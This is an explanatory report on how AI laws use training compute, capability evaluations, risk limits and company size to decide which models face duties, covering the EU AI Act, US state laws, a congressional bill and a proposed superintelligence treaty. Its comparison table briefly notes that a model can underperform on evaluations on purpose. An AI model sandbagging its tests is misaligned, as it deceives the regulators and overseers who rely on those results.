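# Compute Thresholds, Capability Thresholds and the Order of AI Capabilities in AI Regulation

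## What is a regulatory trigger, and what can trigger rules for AI?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence cover only a small group of models or the companies that build them. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and report incidents. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports, along with transparency reports that include risk assessments. Every such law needs a trigger, meaning a condition that a model or company must meet before a duty applies. The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model, its demonstrated capabilities, and the size of its developer.

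*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way to tell which products belong to it. If a law simply covered "the most advanced models", some developers would spend heavily on duties that never applied to them, others would break the law without knowing it, and the courts would have to decide which models were covered. Proportion matters too, because a duty that a giant company can easily meet can put a small one out of business. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, treats thresholds as the standard solution. It uses "threshold" to mean a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny.

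Bank regulation uses a simple measure to decide which banks need closer assessment, and a more detailed one to decide how much capital they must hold. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to write stricter rules for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. It later raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to companies with as little as $100 billion in some circumstances. Assets are easy to look up but are only a rough guide to risk, since a bank with $300 billion can be sound while one with $90 billion is reckless. Banks in the upper tiers must therefore also calculate a score from their size, complexity, links to other institutions and other features, and a high enough score brings an extra capital requirement of at least 1 percent.

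The same rules also show how triggers become less effective over time. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed replacing certain year-end figures with annual averages, because banks have an incentive to reduce those figures just before the measuring date. The proposal would also reduce "cliff effects", where a small change in a bank's score greatly increases its duties, and adjust part of the formula each year for growth and inflation.

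### What a trigger for AI can measure

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, while it processes a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, roughly a thousand such chips would need a year to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, and ten thousand would need a year to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold common in American rules.

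Regulators count operations because their number correlates with risk, although the operations themselves do no harm. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. These correlations are all loose, so Heim and Koessler, who describe them, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a duty applies, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. To find out whether a model has reached that level, someone has to run a capability evaluation. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, experts probe one model in depth for particular abilities and behaviours.

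Entity-based triggers are based on characteristics of the company instead. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours this approach, arguing that risk also comes from the software around a model and the computing power that runs it, and that any technical description of dangerous models may date quickly. *The California Report* is wary. It notes that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look modest by headcount in 2025, and that a headcount or revenue test might cover a huge retailer or carmaker that was only trying out AI. This is a good objection to generic measures of size, but a much weaker one to industry-specific measures, such as a company's spending on AI research. The report itself warns only against customary business metrics.

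The number of users can also trigger rules. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and the AI Act lists a model's reach among the factors the European Commission may weigh. However, nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

### Two kinds of error and three jobs

All of these quantities are proxies for something lawmakers care about but cannot observe directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how a rule can become useless or even counterproductive when the proxy no longer matches the rule's purpose.

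The errors are either false positives, harmless models that the rule covers, or false negatives, dangerous models that it misses. Suppose that developers produce 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a compute threshold covers ten models, four of them dangerous. The six harmless models it covers are false positives, and the fifth dangerous model, which took less compute to train, is a false negative. If the regulator raises the threshold until it covers only five models, the false positives might fall from six to two, but the rule might then miss a second dangerous model.

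How much these errors matter depends on what the trigger does, and it can do at least three things. It can bring a model into scope, so that the developer must notify a regulator or keep records. It can require closer scrutiny, such as capability evaluations, a risk assessment or an outside audit. It can also restrict development or release, either until the developer adds safeguards or altogether. In the example, the six false positives lead to six letters to a regulator if the trigger brings models into scope, six rounds of expert testing if it requires scrutiny, and six harmless products kept from the public if it restricts release. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should attach light, provisional duties to crude measures and reserve burdensome, final ones for measures that track risk more closely.

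False negatives, by contrast, are a reason to set the scope line fairly low and accept many false positives at that stage, where they impose little burden. A dangerous model that falls below the line never reaches the later tests, however good those tests are.

Training compute works well for setting a rule's scope. Developers budget for large training runs in advance, so they can know before a run starts that a duty will apply and can, for example, secure their computers against theft of the model during training. Compute works badly as the sole ground for forbidding a release, because it doesn't show which abilities the model ended up with. The AI Act allows for this by letting a developer whose model crosses the Act's compute threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

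A capability evaluation just before release bears directly on whether the release is safe, but testers need a model to test. *The California Report* points out that it would be awkward to regulate how a developer handles training data if the developer learned only after deployment that the law covered it. Company size can be measured at any time and suits standing duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which of a company's models to hold back.

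Most writers therefore support using compute only for initial screening. *The California Report* would keep it, if at all, as an initial filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) still calls it a useful pre-screen but argues that it cannot govern what happens after training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) disagrees, and would let compute trigger even a pause in development. It argues that evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, and that an advanced system may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. That premise is hard to dispute. But the proposal still depends on capability evaluations to recalibrate the compute threshold over time, and false positives do the most harm when they trigger a pause. The argument is strongest for models well beyond any that exist, because a clean test result would be least reassuring for them. Heim and Koessler partly accept it,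 since they allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds risk thresholds to the two kinds above and gives each kind a different role. Compute thresholds are the initial filter for scrutiny, oversight and some precautions. Capability thresholds are the key trigger for additional safety measures, up to and including a pause. Risk thresholds set the limit on risk directly, as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

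Other industries have long used limits of this last kind. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

In principle, a risk threshold is the best of the three because it concerns the harm itself. But nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as confidently as engineers can estimate the risk from an aircraft. There is little historical data, the technology is general-purpose, and a company that must stay under a limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mostly indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company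 first decides how large an increase in a risk, such as the chance of a deadly biological attack, it would accept. Analysts then map the routes from a model's assistance to an actual attack, including how many people would try and what other obstacles they would face. The capability threshold is the level of assistance at which the estimated risk passes the limit, and testers can check whether a model reaches it. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely this was, which can produce thresholds that are too strict.

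They conclude that compute, capability and risk thresholds "are not substitutes for each other". This rests partly on how well risk can be estimated today, and they say risk thresholds should count for more if the estimates improve. Their point about timing seems more likely to last. Unless forecasts of capability become much better, developers can use only compute, or a similar measure such as the training budget, to know before training that a model will need attention. They also seem right that risk thresholds never quite go away, because whoever picks a capability threshold has taken some view of how much risk is acceptable, whether or not they write it down.

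### Criteria for comparing triggers

Most of the criteria in the literature for judging a trigger fall under seven headings: how closely it tracks danger, how early anyone can tell whether it has been met, how much it costs to apply, how easily outsiders can check it, how hard it is to game, how much legal certainty it gives, and how easily regulators can update it. The comparison below rearranges Heim and Koessler's 2024 assessment of compute and capability under these headings.

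| Criterion | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks danger | Crudely, through a chain of correlations | More closely, though still a proxy |
| Known early | Yes, as an estimate before training | No, only during or after training |
| Cost | Low | High for a thorough evaluation |
| Outside checking | Possible through the companies that supply the computing power | Difficult; checkers need access and expertise |
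| Resists gaming | Fairly well; less compute usually means a weaker model | Poorly; a company can pick its tests, or a model can underperform on purpose |
| Legal certainty | High, since the line is a number | Lower, since experts disagree about what counts as an adequate test |
| Updating | The number is easy to change, but the right direction is unclear | Benchmarks go out of date quickly |

Compute does better than the other triggers in most rows of the table, but the rows are not equally important, and the one where it most clearly falls behind covers the reason for having a rule at all. Heim and Koessler also see an advantage that the table omits, which is that compute rises with the developer's spending. They estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, against $7 million for a 10^25 run, so a high threshold spares most small firms.

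Outside checking matters because a rule can have no effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to companies, and a great many did nothing.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, defined the same class of model in two ways. One definition covered models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. The other was a stopgap that set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models. The first definition matches the actual concern much more closely, but *Legal Considerations* notes that no one could apply it with the certainty of a count of operations.

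The same paper illustrates the problem of updating thresholds with American export controls from the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. A regulator may therefore need the power to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

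For AI, whether an update should raise or lower the threshold can itself be disputed. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they also bring more and smaller developers above it, which is a reason to raise it. One alternative is to define the target relative to the best current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does this by covering general-purpose systems whose performance is within a year of the state of the art. A frontier target like this moves automatically as the best models improve. However, a model with an ability dangerous enough to regulate this year may be out of scope two years later, even if that ability is just as dangerous. A fixed-capability target, set at one level of ability, avoids this problem and covers more developers every year as that level gets cheaper to reach.

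### The order of capabilities

The triggers above depend on whether a model or company crosses a threshold, regardless of what other abilities AI systems already have. Yet it may matter a good deal whether AI can repair software flaws before or after it can exploit them at scale. Lawmakers therefore also face the question of whether rules should respond to the order in which capabilities arrive.

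"Capability sequencing" is a convenient term but has no settled definition, and writers on related ideas mean different things by order. Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, asks whether artificial general intelligence or a decentralised form of collective intelligence emerges first, and argues that the outcome is irreversible. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) is about the lesser abilities a single model needs before it can gain a more dangerous one. Differential technology development, an older idea, concerns how fast protective technologies advance relative to dangerous ones. In its broadest sense, capability sequencing covers the order in which AI systems gain abilities and any attempt to influence or respond to that order.

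## How is training compute counted, and which laws use it?

Developers estimate training compute with one of two formulas, both given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will enforce it, but they don't bind developers or the courts.

One formula works from the design of the model. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total C is

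C ≈ 6 × P × D

The other formula works from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and their utilisation (U), which is the average share of peak speed that they actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the design formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. By the hardware formula, ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would need about 84 days for this training run, at the peak speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for the chip (989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent).

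Now suppose the model still has 400 billion parameters but activates only 40 billion for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do. Training it on the same data takes only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The Commission offers the 6 × P × D shortcut only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer that used the full 400 billion in that formula would overstate this model's compute tenfold.

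Parameter counts can also mislead in the other direction. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Another model, with six times as many parameters but only 3.3 trillion training tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The Commission accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement, partly because developers often have to estimate before training ends. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Compute thresholds offer more legal certainty than capability thresholds, but this margin of error reduces that certainty for models close to the threshold.

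### What goes into the total

The total also depends on which computation is counted, which neither formula specifies. Training usually starts with pre-training, a long run on a very large body of data that builds general abilities, and continues with several shorter stages. The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the cumulative compute of all activities meant to improve the model before release. The Commission's general rule is to include whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any computation that directly updates its parameters.

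The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and its parameters are updated to strengthen whatever earned a high score. The computation for these updates clearly counts, and under the general rule, the computation for generating the attempts almost certainly does too. However, developers may leave out the computation used to train a separate "reward model" that scores the attempts. California's SB 53 is more explicit and includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in the total when it defines a frontier model.

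If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model) and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. It doesn't count the compute behind synthetic data that anyone can download, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer that merges two models by combining their parameters must add up the compute that went into both. Compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to the staff's knowledge doesn't count.

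The most consequential exclusion probably concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs if it keeps them private, but not the compute used to train the parent model. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and distil much of its ability into a small one whose official total is far below 10^25. The parent might still come under the Act, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product. But it isn't clear that producing training data for another model would count as such a process.

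The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model, so further training can take a model over the compute threshold after its release. Developers must keep track of the total training compute for as long as the model exists.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is relative because processing the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. For the dense model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

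If the modifying company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model in the EU's top tier. So a company that modifies the dense model without knowing its training compute faces a much lower cutoff than one that knows it.

The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the first company never reached 10^25 and the second stayed below a third, so on a plain reading neither has to notify anyone. The Commission could still act, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the Act lets the Commission classify models individually.

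### The EU AI Act

The Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers, and compute helps to define both. The lower tier covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for this tier, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. The rule has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the tier even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23. Developers in this tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the documentation duties don't apply to most open-source models.

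The upper tier covers models "with systemic risk", meaning those with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. Developers of models in this tier, including open-source models, must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that reaching 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, several times Heim and Koessler's figure for the computing alone. It expected the rule to affect only a handful of companies.

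A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before pre-training begins, so a notification can arrive months before there is a model to test. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. This usually means showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. Citing safeguards doesn't help, because in the Commission's view a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its developer must keep managing. The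 duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it. If the facts behind that decision change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again.

This procedure uses a fixed compute threshold to identify models at the frontier, but the Commission says that the standard for "high-impact capabilities" will change as models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the best in the world one year and well behind two years later, when its developer would have a much better case for leaving the upper tier. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the presumption should be correct for a shrinking share of the models it covers, and successful rebuttals should become more common than the Act's wording implies.

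The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. The first criteria, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. Designation is therefore the most direct way to cover a model like the mixture-of-experts example, if it turned out to be as capable as its dense counterpart. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new evidence.

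The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), and can add benchmarks and other indicators. Under the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but defends it as the most suitable measure currently available.

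The threshold was still 10^25 in the summer of 2026. That year's package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, mostly affected other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which incorporates the text as of 27 July, marks no changes to the notification and designation procedure. The Omnibus delayed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

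The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. A separate set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

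That figure gives only a partial idea of how wide the lower tier is, because it leaves out companies that had already published a summary or were discussing compliance with the AI Office. The size of the upper tier is harder to establish. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many developers have notified the Commission, or whether any has rebutted the presumption.

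### American laws and bills

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in US Executive Order 14110, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. President Biden issued the order on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counted both integer and floating-point operations, so developers couldn't avoid reporting by switching number formats. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

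California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, had already included models trained with more than 10^26 operations among those it would cover. The version that the legislature passed also required the computing to cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded cheaper training runs as chip prices fell. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute threshold for fine-tuning was a fixed number, whereas the EU later set one relative to the original model's training compute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

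Three states have since enacted narrower laws: California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to a comparison on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' briefings. They also require transparency reports, safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. They apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its headquarters.

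Crossing the 10^26 threshold triggers only some of the duties. Illinois followed California in placing extra duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Any developer of a frontier model in Illinois must publish basic information before release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit, an audit that neither California nor New York requires. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 training run costs about $70 million, so a well-funded start-up could plausibly meet the compute test while staying well below the revenue test.

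In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would attach much heavier consequences to the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above the threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could release a covered model, even as open source, without complying, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day.

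The bill comes close to letting a crude measure, compute, decide whether a model may be released, which most writers advise against. But it makes release depend on cooperation with the tests and sets no score that a model must reach. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold could still release it, after delay and intrusive testing. The department would also have to use what it learned to draft a permanent oversight system, with options that could include licensing and even nationalisation.

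The procedure for updates is a more serious weakness. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The export controls of the 1990s became ineffective even though the government could raise their threshold repeatedly, and a definition that needs a vote in Congress would probably lag further behind. The European procedure is faster, but it gives the body that enforces the law a good deal of discretion, and some legislators will think that changing who must submit to federal testing should require a vote.

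### How many models are above each line

Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026, according to the comparison on Mondaq. It also cites unnamed analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would mean the number nearly doubled every year between those dates. The number above the EU's line must be higher in each of those years, because it also includes models between 10^25 and 10^26.

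These projections come from an unnamed source and should be treated with caution, but steady growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold is likely as developers keep spending more. American state laws would then apply to many models that are no longer near the frontier, although the revenue test would limit how many companies have the heavier duties. In the EU, more developers could plausibly argue that their models are not among the most advanced, and the Commission would have to consider each case individually or raise the threshold.

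### Compute as a ceiling

The laws above use compute as a filter to pick out models for closer attention. Pistillo and colleagues defend this use but warn against making the threshold "an end in and of itself". They also think compute could matter where no statute sets a threshold. A court might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm, and an agency might use compute as a rough sign of a threat to national security.

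Proposals to halt the development of superintelligence set a ceiling on training compute instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's upper threshold and a hundredth of the American one, so it would rule out both models in the worked example.

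| Threshold | Main consequence above it | Dense model, 3.6 × 10^25 | Mixture-of-experts model, 3.6 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU lower tier, 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Covered | Covered |
| Proposed treaty, 10^24 | Ban on training | Banned | Banned |
| EU upper tier, 10^25 | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | Covered | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | Not covered | Not covered |
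| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 10^26 | Federal testing as a condition of release | Not covered | Not covered |

The ceiling is also below the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would let people keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale. According to the proposal, the ceiling is this low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous superintelligence, and a ceiling set too high could lead to human extinction.

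False positives do little harm when a threshold is used as a filter. Supporters of a ceiling accept them because they think a single false negative could be fatal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI. A rebuttal like the EU's would be impossible, since a developer can't show that a model is harmless if it isn't allowed to train it. Whether giving up those uses is justified depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and on whether anything less drastic would prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk far lower, or who expects safety research to keep up, has little reason to accept a ban on training models smaller than many in use today.

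Enforcement would also have to differ, because the EU relies first on developers' own estimates, with a 30 percent margin, and two rival powers would be unlikely to trust each other's figures. The agreement would track AI chips from the factory onwards and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for that chip, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. The chip limit would make a secret run above the ceiling very slow, but do little to stop small runs that lack the required approval.

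Better algorithms would gradually weaken the ceiling, because each year developers could build a more capable model with the same 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would also restrict research on training methods, though as narrowly as possible. This restriction looks like the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Inspectors have some chance of finding the thousands of specialised chips that a frontier training run needs, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm with far less equipment.

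## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

Every threshold in the table above rests on the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable, so the most dangerous abilities should appear first in the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler defend this assumption with scaling laws, the finding across many experiments that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows. A model's abilities track its prediction error less closely. Some abilities appear to arrive in jumps, and on a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks still larger models did better again. Risk tracks ability less closely still, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can cope with them.

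Heim and Koessler still consider compute the best first filter, mostly for practical reasons: developers know the figure before training, calculating it costs little, the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data, and a high threshold spares small firms. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it starts a full ecological risk assessment. Heim and Koessler would not use compute thresholds for most AI rules. Rules against discrimination in hiring, for example, should apply however little compute went into the software.

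### The objections of Hooker, Ball and Newsom

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, disputes the link between compute and ability. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, a growing number of large models scored below the best small one. Hooker credits cleaner training data and better training methods for the smaller models' results. She adds that no government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

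Comparisons in which small models beat larger ones are weaker evidence than they look, because they are based on parameter counts rather than training compute. A small model can take more operations to train than a large one if it processes enough data. The small models were also newer. The comparisons show that a given amount of compute produces more ability every year, which is a serious problem for a fixed threshold, but they don't show that compute matters little among models from the same period.

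In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), AI policy analyst Dean Ball observes that banks generally want to grow, whereas AI companies would cut their compute costs even without regulation. A compute threshold gives them another reason to do so, and some developers may deliberately keep their models below it. The contrast is imperfect because banks also have reasons to trim their reported figures. But a bank can reverse those cuts after the reporting date, whereas a more efficient training method is a permanent gain that other companies can learn.

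Ball then argues that if regulators keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, they will cover only the largest companies, which he thinks already test their models extensively, and miss smaller developers that soon reach the same abilities with less compute. But if regulators leave the threshold alone, falling compute prices will eventually push much of the industry over it. At most, he would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs and otherwise rely on existing law, technical standards and shared red-teaming methods. He later favoured rules triggered by characteristics of the company.

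Newsom (2024) made similar arguments in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

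Newsom's veto letter gives no example of a small but dangerous model, and a law can deal with specialised models separately, as Executive Order 14110 did by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on biological sequences. The letter's point about where a model is used is a stronger objection to a general AI law than to one about catastrophic misuse, since an attacker can use a model anywhere. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties, so his main objection may have been to the duties that the threshold triggered.

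*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer shortly after the veto, replies that a filter need not measure risk exactly. Regulators would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and restrict only those found to be dangerous. Testing every new model instead would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models with no realistic chance of being dangerous, and many start-ups could not afford the tests. If the tests found nothing alarming, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation of models.

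This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure, and Heim and Koessler answer Hooker in much the same way. It barely addresses Ball's argument about time, because *Transformer* expressly sets aside what should happen once dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. The answer also relies on the factual claim that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

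### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

That claim stopped being true within a year. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, on useful tasks such as coding. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. They then learned to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training followed by $2 million of the new training produces the same performance as $200 million of pre-training followed by $2 million of the older kind.

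GPT-5 was not an isolated case. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models used less than roughly 6 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would still have covered most of them, but the American threshold of 10^26 would have missed many of the best models. Much of the dispute about using compute as a filter is therefore about where to set the threshold. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more than GPT-4.5, because developers could not keep multiplying the compute used in later stages of training for much more than another year without noticeably raising the total.

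All these figures are uncertain, since leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list that runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 models above the EU's threshold and another 22 that might be. Where a developer gave too little detail, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for instance, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it above the threshold. These estimates also can't be used to test whether compute tracks ability, because they assume that it does.

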